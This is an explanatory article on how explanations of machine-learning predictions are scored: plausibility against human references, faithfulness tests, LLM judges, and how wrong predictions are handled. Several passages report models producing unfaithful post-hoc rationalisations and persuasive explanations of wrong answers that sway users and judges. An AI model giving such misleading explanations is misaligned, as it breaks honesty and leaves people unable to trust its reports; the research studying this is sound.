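# How model explanations are scored, and whether the score should depend on the prediction being correct

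## What an explanation of a prediction can be an explanation of

A machine learning model takes an input, such as a photograph and a question about it, and returns an output, such as the short answer "yes". Researchers call this output a prediction, even when it has nothing to do with the future. To measure how often a model is right, they run it on a dataset in which human annotators have already written down the correct answer to every input, called the gold label. A prediction counts as wrong when it differs from the gold label.

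Many models can give an explanation with each prediction. The field that studies these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms that people can understand. Researchers score explanations to compare models and methods, but they disagree on whether the score should depend on the prediction being correct. This disagreement is hard to state clearly without first asking what the explanation explains, because the same sentence can be a good explanation of one thing and a bad explanation of another.

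### The forms an explanation takes

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the prediction. The parts are words in a text or small regions in an image. For images, software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap, with the influential regions in the strongest colours. Often a separate procedure computes the numbers after the model has made its prediction. Nauta and colleagues point out that an unreasonable-looking heatmap may then come from a flaw in either the model or the procedure, and nobody can tell which by looking at it.

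An extractive rationale consists of words or regions selected from the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, illustrates this with a pair of sentences. In the first, a white race dog with the number eight runs on a track; in the second, a white race dog runs around his yard. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the gold label is "contradiction". An extractive rationale might consist of the words "track" and "yard", leaving the reader to work out the connection. Researchers usually require the selection to be short and to suffice for making the prediction without the rest of the text. Some also want it to contain all the evidence for the prediction.

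A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences. It can include knowledge that the input lacks, so it is the natural form for tasks that need some reasoning. In the dogs example, the human explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", a fact that neither input sentence contains.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. In the dogs example, it might say that this dog is on a race track and race tracks are not in yards, so the sentences cannot both be true of the same run. It differs from other free text because the steps come first and the model may use them to choose its answer, though only experiments can show whether it does. An explanation written after the answer comes too late to influence it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when a user asks a model to explain an answer it has already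 given, the model runs a further computation with that answer as part of its input, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. It could instead work backwards from the answer to a plausible explanation.

A system can give several forms of explanation at once. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) showed their model a picture of a hot dog and asked whether it was a healthy meal. The model answered "no", wrote a sentence that mentioned the hot dog and its toppings, and marked the hot dog in the picture.

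### Why the model gave the answer, and why the answer is right

Someone who asks why a model answered "yes" may want to know why the model gave that answer or why "yes" is right, and English uses "because" in replying to either question. Explaining why the model gave the answer means describing which parts of the input affected it and what it computed from them. Explaining why "yes" is right means describing the photograph, the patient or whatever else the question was about.

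The distinction is much older than current models. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, traces it to expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules. Many early ones explained a conclusion by putting the relevant rules into words. This proved inadequate, so developers began to add justifications, which argued for the decision. Some researchers reported that justifications made people more willing to adopt the systems, but the review also warns that a justification can become persuasion. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, which need not aim to describe how the decision was actually made.

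Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) made the same distinction for image recognition in *Generating Visual Explanations*, using a water bird as the example. They call "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" an introspection explanation (a filter is a component of the network that responds to some visual pattern). They call "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" a justification explanation. They built a system that gives justification explanations because they reasoned that these would be more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision. The system first classifies the bird and then writes a sentence from the image and the predicted species, so the sentence describes the bird and is not a record of how the system classified it.

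The evidence a model uses to reach an answer can differ from the evidence it uses to explain that answer, even when the answer is right. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks et al., 2016) describes a model that produces one heatmap while it answers a question and another while it writes its explanation. When asked what the person in a picture was doing, the model correctly answered "skiing". It concentrated on the skis and the legs while answering, but while explaining it concentrated on the kind of evidence its explanation mentioned, such as the snowy hill. Both sets of evidence support "skiing", but only the first heatmap shows much about how the model reached that answer.

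In datasets of human explanations, people explain why an answer is right. For VQA-X, their dataset of questions about photographs, Park and colleagues showed annotators the image, the question and the answer, and asked for words that could follow "because". The annotators were not shown a model, so they could not have described one. They also explained only the answer they were given. If a model gives a different answer, the dataset has a human explanation only for the gold label, not for the model's answer.

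Current work distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg use plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction.

### Right and wrong answers from two models

*Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training* (Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022) prints the outputs of its own model, OFA-X, and an earlier model used for comparison, NLX-GPT, on the first 27 examples of VQA-X. Each model uses a single text-generating component to write an answer, then "because", then an explanation. Going by the gold labels printed alongside, OFA-X got two of the 27 answers wrong and NLX-GPT got nine.

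Asked whether a computer mouse was wireless, both models answered yes, because there is no cord coming out of it. The annotators gave the same answer and reason. If the missing cord actually led the models to answer "yes", it explains both why they gave that answer and why the answer is right. An explanation can do both only if the prediction is right and the model reached it for good reasons. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point about image classifiers. An accurate explanation of a classifier's behaviour will look sensible to people if the classifier relies on the object it is supposed to recognise, and wrong if it relies on something else.

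A model can be right for poor reasons. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) discusses a model that distinguishes bees from flies. In one example, the model predicts "bee" and the heatmap highlights the flower. The heatmap may be an accurate account of the model, which a developer would find useful, but the flower is a weak reason for calling the insect a bee because flies visit flowers too. A description of the insect's body would give a better reason but a less accurate account of the model.

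When a prediction is wrong, no true explanation can show why the answer is right, but one can still show why the model gave it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) accept in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model may predict incorrectly and still faithfully explain the reasoning behind its prediction. Models also argue for wrong answers, but any such argument must contain a false statement, a step that does not follow, or evidence that is true and relevant but points to the wrong answer.

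Two of NLX-GPT's errors occur in different places. Asked "is it summer?" about a photograph, the model answered yes, because there is snow on the ground. The gold label is "no", and the annotators' reason is that there is snow on the ground and people are wearing winter gear. OFA-X answered correctly and also gave the snow as its reason. NLX-GPT's statement about the snow is therefore true, and its error is in the step from snow to summer. Even without seeing the photograph, a reader would notice that the explanation undercuts the answer.

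NLX-GPT was asked whether a toilet was clean and answered no, because there is dirt all over the seat. The explanation supports the answer, since a toilet with dirt all over the seat is not clean. But it contradicts the annotators, who reported no dirt or marks inside or out, and the gold label is "yes". A reader without the photograph could not tell that anything was wrong.

Either explanation could still be a true account of how the model reached its answer. NLX-GPT may have misidentified a shadow on the seat as dirt and answered "no" for that reason, or it may have produced "no" in some other way and then generated words that commonly follow "no" in answers about toilets. In the summer case, it may have detected the snow and drawn the wrong conclusion, or it may have produced "yes" without using the snow and then described the most prominent thing in the picture. The printed text is compatible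 with all of these possibilities, so finding out which is true requires tests on the model itself.

The gold label can also be disputed. For another photograph in the set, the question is whether a bed is made. Both models answered yes, but the gold label is "no" because the top blanket does not lie flat over the whole bed. OFA-X's explanation was that the quilt is folded, the pillows are arranged and the sheets are smooth, and many people would call that a made bed. Plüster and colleagues list this among the examples where OFA-X gives a more plausible and concrete explanation than NLX-GPT, although the answer it explains is wrong by the gold label.

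### The four combinations

A prediction is right or wrong, and its explanation may or may not convince people. Plüster and colleagues printed outputs that include examples of all four combinations.

| | Convincing explanation | Unconvincing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | Is the mouse wireless? Yes, because no cord comes out of it (both models) | Is this food healthy? No, because it is Friday night football (OFA-X) |
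| **Wrong prediction** | Is the toilet clean? No, because there is dirt all over the seat (NLX-GPT) | Is it summer? Yes, because there is snow on the ground (NLX-GPT) |

The placement of the toilet example depends on the assumption that the reader cannot easily check the claim. But anyone looking at a spotless toilet seat will reject the claim at once. The assumption is more realistic for material that takes training to read, such as medical scans, or for a long document the reader has not opened.

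*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* calls a plausible explanation of a wrong decision a "misleading explanation". It does not apply the term to an implausible explanation of a right decision, partly because such an explanation can be useful. The heatmap on the flower can expose a bias in the model, and in other cases an odd-looking explanation might point to something people had not known.

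*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar grid for AI advice on chest X-rays, but it sorts explanations by factual correctness. Three radiologists rated correctness from 1 to 7, and the median rating separates high from low. A highly rated explanation is "convincing" when the advice is right and "misleading" when it is wrong. A poorly rated one is "confusing" when the advice is right and "revealing" when it is wrong, since its errors can alert the doctor. By that criterion, the summer and toilet examples would probably trade places. The true statement about snow would count as misleading, though it would hardly mislead anyone, and the false statement about dirt would count as revealing. In what follows, a misleading explanation is a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction, whether or not its individual statements are true.

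Explanations of correct predictions are fairly easy to score, since good ones earn high scores and poor ones earn low scores. How a benchmark treats wrong predictions also matters little for the explanation about snow and summer, which would score badly on its merits anyway. The dispute is over convincing explanations of wrong predictions, which some benchmarks drop, some score as zero, some score like any other explanation and some report separately. Someone who wants explanations to show why answers are right has reason to refuse credit to the explanation that cites dirt on the toilet seat, because there was no dirt. That reason doesn't apply if the aim is to learn why the model answered as it did, because a model that mistook a shadow for dirt and then reported dirt has explained its answer accurately.

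This combination matters to users too. In the user study *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a language model's reasoning judged its answers correct more often, whether the answers were right or wrong.

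## Plausibility: agreement with human reasons

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that an explanation can be plausible, meaning convincing to people, without being correct or matching the model's reasoning. To measure plausibility, some researchers compare the model's explanation with a reference, which is the explanation a human annotator gave for the same input. Others ask people, or more recently another language model, to rate the explanation.

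Such measures are among the most common in the field. Nauta and colleagues, who call the property coherence, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and coherence was one of the two properties these papers measured most often. Many measured only one property, often coherence. Another 33% of the 312 offered only examples that looked reasonable, which is an informal test of plausibility.

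### Overlap between selections

When the explanation and the reference are both selections from the input, researchers can measure how much they overlap. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven text datasets in *ERASER* in which annotators had marked the evidence for the gold label. They considered requiring an exact match too harsh, so they used measures that give partial credit.

Suppose a film review reads "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and the gold label is "positive". An annotator marks the last four words, "the acting is superb". A model predicts "positive" and selects "but the acting". Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, here 2 of 3. Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model also selected, here 2 of 4. Token F1 combines the two:

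F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words that both the human and the model selected, divided by the number that at least one of them selected. Here it is 2/5, or 0.40. If the model had selected "acting is superb" instead, token F1 would be 0.86 and IoU would be 0.75.

For a single pair of selections, each measure can be calculated from the other, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). They give different information in DeYoung and colleagues' scoring because of a threshold. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected passage as a match if its IoU with some annotated passage is above 0.5, then calculate an F1 score from the matches. By that rule, "acting is superb" is a match and "but the acting" is not.

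A feature attribution provides no selection to compare until someone picks a cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids this choice by using every cut-off. Suppose an attribution ranks the words of the review in the order "superb", "drags", "acting", "is", "the", with the rest below. A common way to calculate the area is to go down the list, note the precision at each word from the reference, and average the results. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 0.80. A ranking with all four reference words at the top would score 1.

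For images, the reference is usually an outline of the relevant object or a record of where people looked. Researchers can keep the strongest part of a heatmap and calculate its IoU with the outlined region. In the simpler pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its strongest point lies inside the region, and the result is the share of images with a hit. Nauta and colleagues warn that such scores measure only agreement with expectations. For example, the heatmap that highlights the flower and not the bee would score badly against an outline of the bee even if it described the model correctly.

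People don't fully agree on the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found an average token F1 of 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, 0.80 for film reviews and 0.87 for fact-checking. A model that scores 0.65 on the yes/no questions may therefore be about as close to the reference as another person. Many references are also incomplete, because the annotators marked enough evidence to support the label and then stopped. If a model selects a good reason that they left out, it loses precision. DeYoung and colleagues dealt with this by collecting exhaustive annotations for parts of several datasets.

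### Similarity to a written reference

Free-text explanations are harder to compare because two good ones can have almost nothing in common. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images and explain their answers, gives the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" Two people might answer "yes", one because she has a big smile and the other because her team just scored a goal.

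BLEU, a score from machine translation, is based on the share of words and short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. It deducts for text shorter than the reference. The two explanations of the girl's happiness share only the words "because", "her" and "a", and no two-word sequence, so a BLEU score that counts word pairs is zero.

BERTScore is less strict because it gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word's meaning and context. Precision is the average similarity between each word in the generated text and its closest match in the reference. Recall is the same calculation starting from the words of the reference, and the final score is usually the F1 of the two. "Grinning" can therefore earn credit for "smiling", but an explanation that mentions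 a goal still gives a different reason from one that mentions a smile.

### Ratings by people

Kayser and colleagues regarded human ratings as the gold standard for free text, but found that earlier studies had asked annotators different questions and calculated the results differently. They settled on one question: "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" Annotators chose "yes" (1), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). Three people rated each explanation, and its score was the average of the three ratings.

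Each annotator first had to answer the question about the image, and the researchers discarded the ratings of those who got it wrong. Annotators then rated the model's explanation and the human one for the same item without knowing which was which. For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 300 items that the model had answered correctly.

The human explanations used as references averaged only 79 out of 100, and the best model's averaged 69. Annotators could also say what was wrong with an explanation. They judged that 25% of the best model's explanations did not sufficiently justify the answer, like the one about snow and summer, and that 16% were untrue to the image, like the one about dirt on the toilet seat.

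### How well automatic scores track ratings

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers report an automatic score instead. This is reasonable only if the two roughly agree. Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic scores with human ratings on 3,566 generated explanations. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the explanations identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. BERTScore had the highest correlation, at 0.29, and the version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words reached 0.22.

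BERTScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.43 on VQA-X, which has fairly simple questions about photographs, but only 0.14 on VCR, which has questions about film scenes that require guesses about what people intend. BLEU had no significant correlation with the ratings on VCR. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the correlations are weaker on VCR because its answers can be explained in more ways. All of these figures come from explanations of correct predictions, so they do not measure how the scores behave on wrong ones.

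Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, object to relying on automatic scores. They call them proxy scores because researchers use them in place of what they actually care about, the benefit to users. They cite an earlier study of explanations of probability models, in which the best of 11 automatic scores correlated at 0.39 with human ratings, while two kinds of human rating correlated at 0.82 with each other.

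They also ran their own study on HotpotQA, a task in which a system answers a question from Wikipedia articles and selects the sentences that support its answer. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated ten systems from the public leaderboard and five artificial ones. The workers judged, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5. Scores for the answer correlated closely with people's judgements of whether the answer was correct, but no score for the explanation correlated that closely with any rating.

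The leaderboard ranks systems by a single score for both the answer and the supporting sentences. In the study, this score's correlation with the human ratings fell from moderate to low or even negative as newer systems replaced older ones. Schuff and colleagues attribute the decline to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. With only ten real systems, the trend is suggestive at most, but the weak correlations are consistent with the earlier work.

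Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments for automatic scores: user studies are rarely replicable, they favour simple explanations that match what people already expect, and they are too slow when a small change of settings produces thousands of new explanations. These are good reasons to want an automatic score, but they don't show that BLEU or BERTScore is valid.

### An early comparison with human explanations

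*Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) introduced FEB, a benchmark for models that learn to explain their predictions from a few dozen examples. Its four text tasks are deciding how two sentences relate (E-SNLI), answering common-sense questions (ECQA), spotting the more nonsensical of two sentences (ComVE) and detecting offensive posts (SBIC). Annotators rated explanations on the e-ViL scale, again only for correct predictions. Explanations from GPT-3, then a leading language model, averaged 51 out of 100, while human explanations averaged 76.

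Even the 51 slightly overstates the quality of GPT-3's explanations, because half of the rated SBIC posts were harmless, and the expected explanation for these is a stock sentence saying that the post implies nothing offensive. GPT-3 scored 93 on harmless posts and 53 on offensive ones. On the common-sense questions, the annotators' agreement about GPT-3's explanations was barely above chance.

BERTScore also appears to contradict people in FEB, mostly because of how wrong predictions were scored. A much smaller model with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on BERTScore in three of the four tasks, yet people preferred GPT-3's explanations in all four. Marasović and colleagues set BERTScore to zero wherever the prediction was wrong, and the smaller model was more accurate in those three tasks. Dividing each BERTScore by the model's accuracy gives the average for correct predictions, shown in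 the third column.

| Task (3B model / GPT-3) | BERTScore with zeros | BERTScore, correct predictions | Human rating, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 79.1 / 59.8 | 90.5 / 91.4 | 41.6 / 42.4 |
| ECQA | 59.0 / 54.4 | 89.5 / 89.8 | 34.2 / 45.1 |
| ComVE | 81.0 / 67.6 | 91.0 / 91.4 | 33.4 / 42.2 |
| SBIC | 68.9 / 71.5 | 96.1 / 96.4 | 64.2 / 72.7 |

Without the zeros, BERTScore ranks the models in the same order as human ratings in every task, but its scores for them barely differ. In ComVE, a difference of nearly 9 points in human ratings corresponds to 0.4 points of BERTScore, so almost any difference in accuracy will outweigh that gap once the zeros are included.

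### Rubrics and language-model judges

GPT-3's ratings are now dated, and recent studies have found different faults in model explanations. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that human explanations are the standard to match. They wrote a rubric, like those teachers use to mark essays, and applied it to explanations by people and by six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Evaluators check whether an explanation has the required parts, such as a reason and evidence, and then whether it meets criteria such as coherence, conciseness and plausibility. Few explanations failed, but those from models failed mainly because they were too wordy, while those from people were most often incoherent.

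Two experts and GPT-4o applied the rubric to 920 explanations, and GPT-4o then assessed another 4,140 alone. A language model judge needs no reference and costs far less than hiring people. *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that studies of other kinds of text report moderate to strong correlations between model and human judgments, but that little of this work covers the outputs of explanation methods.

Results for explanations are mixed and depend on the criterion. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of software failures, judges and people largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix. They disagreed on brevity, where the judges passed about 90% of explanations and people passed 58%. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between its judges and a user study, but the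 highest correlations were about 0.5, so the study may have been too small to detect a real relationship.

Two studies of cases from the European Court of Human Rights found weak agreement between LLM judges and humans. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges' scores had correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the average scores of three human annotators, although the judges agreed with each other much better than the humans did. The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own. But the humans barely agreed on how comprehensive the explanations were (0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and no judge could correlate strongly with an average of such inconsistent ratings. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with a single expert on 30 documents and found at most fair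 agreement, with wide margins of error.

Better models may narrow the gap between model and human ratings. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that larger models came closer to human ratings of explanations for recommendations. It also found that both people and models rated longer explanations higher, so their agreement can partly reflect the length of the explanations.

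Judges' verdicts also depend on how the question is worded. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of why an application or request was denied. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone was enough to bar them. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. Judges asked whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, including ones like this, where acting on the explanation would still leave the applicant ineligible. A strong judge did detect the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

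One remedy is to split the assessment, since a single overall rating could hide false claims in an otherwise useful explanation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to score written explanations of a language model's internal state. One judge answered questions using only the explanation, another checked its claims against the source text the model had been reading, and a third assessed the writing. For four published systems, the first judge classified the source text correctly about 80% to 86% of the time, yet the second found that more than three quarters of the claims were unsupported or false.

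Judges have particular trouble when the prediction is wrong. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, without the gold label. On average, the judges rejected 42% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when the same answers came with an ordinary justification and 29% when they came with a chain of thought. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations mostly made them more accepting overall. Text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific did not have this effect. Most judges became more accepting when they saw a justification, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers.

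These judges were assessing answers, but the result also matters for scoring explanations. If an explanation's score depends on the prediction being correct, a judge without the gold label has to decide whether the prediction is correct, and the explanation can sway that decision. Benchmarks with gold labels can avoid this problem by checking the prediction separately.

### When the reference explains a different answer

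Human references normally explain the gold label, so when a model's prediction is correct, the similarity of its explanation to a reference is some evidence that the explanation is plausible. An explanation for an incorrect prediction supports a different answer than the reference does.

Token F1 can score a sensible explanation below a bad one, as the film review shows. Suppose the model predicts "negative" and selects "The plot drags". This is a sensible reason to call a review negative, but it shares no words with the annotator's selection, so its token F1 is 0. If the model makes the same prediction but selects "the acting is superb", its token F1 is 1, although praise for the acting is not a reason to call a review negative.

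The same thing happens in free text. NLX-GPT justified its answer that it is summer by saying there is snow on the ground, which overlaps almost word for word with the annotators' explanation. BLEU and BERTScore would both reward the overlap because neither calculation uses the predicted answer. When a prediction is wrong, similarity to the reference can therefore be a poor measure of how many people the explanation convinces.

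Ratings can avoid this flaw if raters know which answer they should consider. The e-ViL question refers to "the answer", which is unambiguous there because the sample includes only correct predictions. For a wrong prediction, someone has to choose whether "the answer" means the gold label or the model's prediction. The snow explanation would deserve a "yes" if it means the gold label and a "no" if it means the prediction.

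*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) judges explanations against the model's answer. Its raters use a scale from 1 to 7 to judge, among other things, whether an explanation avoids contradicting the predicted label or the input text. The snow explanation fails this test, but the one about the dirty toilet seat fails only if the rater checks the photograph.

Rating explanations of wrong answers this way also lets researchers compare them with explanations of right ones. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues kept both kinds and found that, in three of their four tasks, wrong answers tended to come with reasons without support, while right answers more often came with supporting evidence. In the fourth task, detecting logical fallacies, the language models tended to write their most elaborate and persuasive explanations when they were wrong.

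## Faithfulness: agreement with what the model did

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

People cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. For the same reason, nobody can write a reference explanation to compare it with. Researchers instead change the input, the explanation or the model itself, and check whether the output responds as it should if the explanation is true.

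No explanation is likely to pass every such experiment, because an explanation is always simpler than the computation it describes and will not match it on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful.

### Faithful but implausible, plausible but unfaithful

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* gives an example of a faithful explanation that looks absurd. A very simple model recognises handwritten digits by multiplying every pixel's value by a weight and adding up the results, separately for each digit from 0 to 9. It predicts the digit with the highest total. A heatmap of these products shows exactly how the model arrived at a total. The researchers then changed the weights of the pixel in the top left corner so that it added the same large amount to all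 ten totals. The predictions didn't change, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the strongest point of every heatmap was now in the corner instead of on the digit, so the score in the pointing game fell from 100% to 0%.

The heatmap exactly accounted for the totals both before and after the change. Someone who wanted to know why the model chose 7 over 1 could still object that the corner had no effect on that choice. Even for a model this simple, an explanation can be faithful to one part of the computation but uninformative about another.

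Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, a system in which a separate component learns from human explanations to write its own. Its explanations will resemble those people write, but nothing ties them to how the model made its prediction. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with one such plausible explanation. They argue that this may be the worst case of all if the judge believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

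An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because they could tell from them which predictions to trust. But the highlighted text has no special influence on any prediction, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness.

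### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

If a rationale contains the words that led to a prediction, then deleting them should make the model less confident, and keeping only them should leave its confidence about the same. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into measures for the ERASER benchmark. Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted from the full input. Then:

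comprehensiveness = *p*(full input) − *p*(input without the rationale)

sufficiency = *p*(full input) − *p*(rationale alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the rationale was removed. Sufficiency measures the confidence lost when everything except the rationale is removed, so a low or negative value is good.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give different results for the same rationale. Suppose a review praises both the acting and the music, and either would be enough for the model to predict "positive". A rationale with only the praise for the acting has good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the model would still predict "positive" from the praise for the music if the rationale were removed.

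Both measures work on wrong predictions. The review from the previous section, "The plot drags but the acting is superb", has the gold label "positive". Suppose the model predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.80 and selects "The plot drags" as its rationale. Suppose also that the probability of "negative" falls to 0.15 without those three words and rises to 0.95 with only those words.

comprehensiveness = 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65

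sufficiency = 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15

Both results are good. The complaint about the plot accounts for most of the model's confidence in "negative" and is enough on its own for the model to reach that answer. The rationale is a faithful explanation of a mistake, although its token F1 is 0. The calculation did not use the gold label.

A researcher could easily put the gold class into the formulas by accident, since most evaluation code has access to the gold labels. This can reverse the result when the prediction is wrong, but it makes no difference when the prediction is correct, because the gold and predicted classes are then the same. The table compares two possible rationales for the same prediction, again with invented probabilities. For the second rationale, the probability of "negative" is 0.94 without the selected words and 0.03 with only those words.

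| Selected words | Comprehensiveness, predicted class | Sufficiency, predicted class | Comprehensiveness, gold class | Sufficiency, gold class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plot drags" | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| "the acting is superb" | −0.14 | 0.77 | 0.14 | −0.77 |

The measures favour the words that led the model to "negative" when they are calculated for the predicted class. Using the gold class instead favours the praise for the acting, which the model underweighted. With only two classes, this switch flips the sign, because any probability one class loses goes to the other.

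With three or more classes, comprehensiveness computed on the gold class can miss the rationale's effect entirely. Suppose a model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.70, "entailment" 0.28 and the gold label, "contradiction", 0.02. Deleting the rationale changes these to 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. Comprehensiveness is 0.50 for the predicted class but 0 for the gold class, even though the deletion changed the prediction from "neutral" to "entailment". Errors like this are a reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation to keep gold labels out of faithfulness tests.

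A model could score well by selecting the entire input, which gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 and leaves nothing when deleted, so the length of the explanation has to be controlled. When an explanation gives every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues take as many of the top words as human annotators selected on average in that dataset. They also repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

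They used this average to compare several ways of scoring words for the same model. Attention scores come from weights inside the model that control how much each word contributes to an intermediate result. LIME deletes various words, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. The table shows the scores for film reviews. AUPRC measures agreement with the human annotation.

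| Source of the word scores | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed better with people, while LIME did better on the faithfulness tests. Both explained the same predictions, so the model's accuracy cannot account for the difference. However, LIME had an advantage because it finds important words by deleting words, and the comprehensiveness test also works by deleting words.

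### Deletion and insertion curves

Images have so many pixels that deleting one isn't very informative, so researchers blank out pixels gradually, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and record the model's confidence in its prediction after each step. Plotting these values gives a deletion curve, which should fall quickly if the heatmap is faithful. For an insertion curve, researchers start with a blank image and restore the most important pixels first, so the curve should rise quickly.

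In an invented example, an image has four regions and the model's confidence is 0.90. Blanking the regions in the order given by one heatmap lowers the confidence to 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and all five values average 0.40. A second heatmap gives a different order, which produces confidences of 0.90, 0.85, 0.65, 0.30 and 0.10, with an average of 0.56. The first heatmap is better by this test because it ranked the regions that mattered most highest.

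*A Unified Study* found a case where the test gives an absurd result. The study used a version called pixel flipping to compare heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, with heatmaps made of random numbers, on an image classifier called VGG-16. The classifier's performance fell faster when pixels were masked in random order, so by the test's logic the random numbers explained the classifier better than Grad-CAM did.

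A likely reason is that random masking scatters dots over the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's important pixels lie close together. A photograph covered in dots is unlike anything in the training data, so a classifier can fail on it even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Similarly, in the film review example, a model's probabilities for "The plot drags but" may reflect how unusual the fragment is as well as the loss of evidence.

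The test settings also affect the score. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, cite several studies in which the results changed considerably with the size of the masked patches or the way researchers filled them in. They also point out that a score means little by itself. Some predictions collapse whichever pixels are removed first, so a score that is excellent for one image may be average for another.

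Their remedy is to reverse the heatmap's ranking, score it again, and subtract that score from the original. The difference will be large if the order of the pixels matters and the heatmap ranks them correctly. If the difference is near zero, the heatmap is probably no better than a random one. They tested the method on a dataset with ten features, where they could score all 3,628,800 possible rankings. The corrected score put about 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original score did. Comparing against random rankings instead required more than six of them to do as well. The correction makes a score easier to interpret, but the model still receives unfamiliar inputs, because scoring the reversed ranking also requires masked images.

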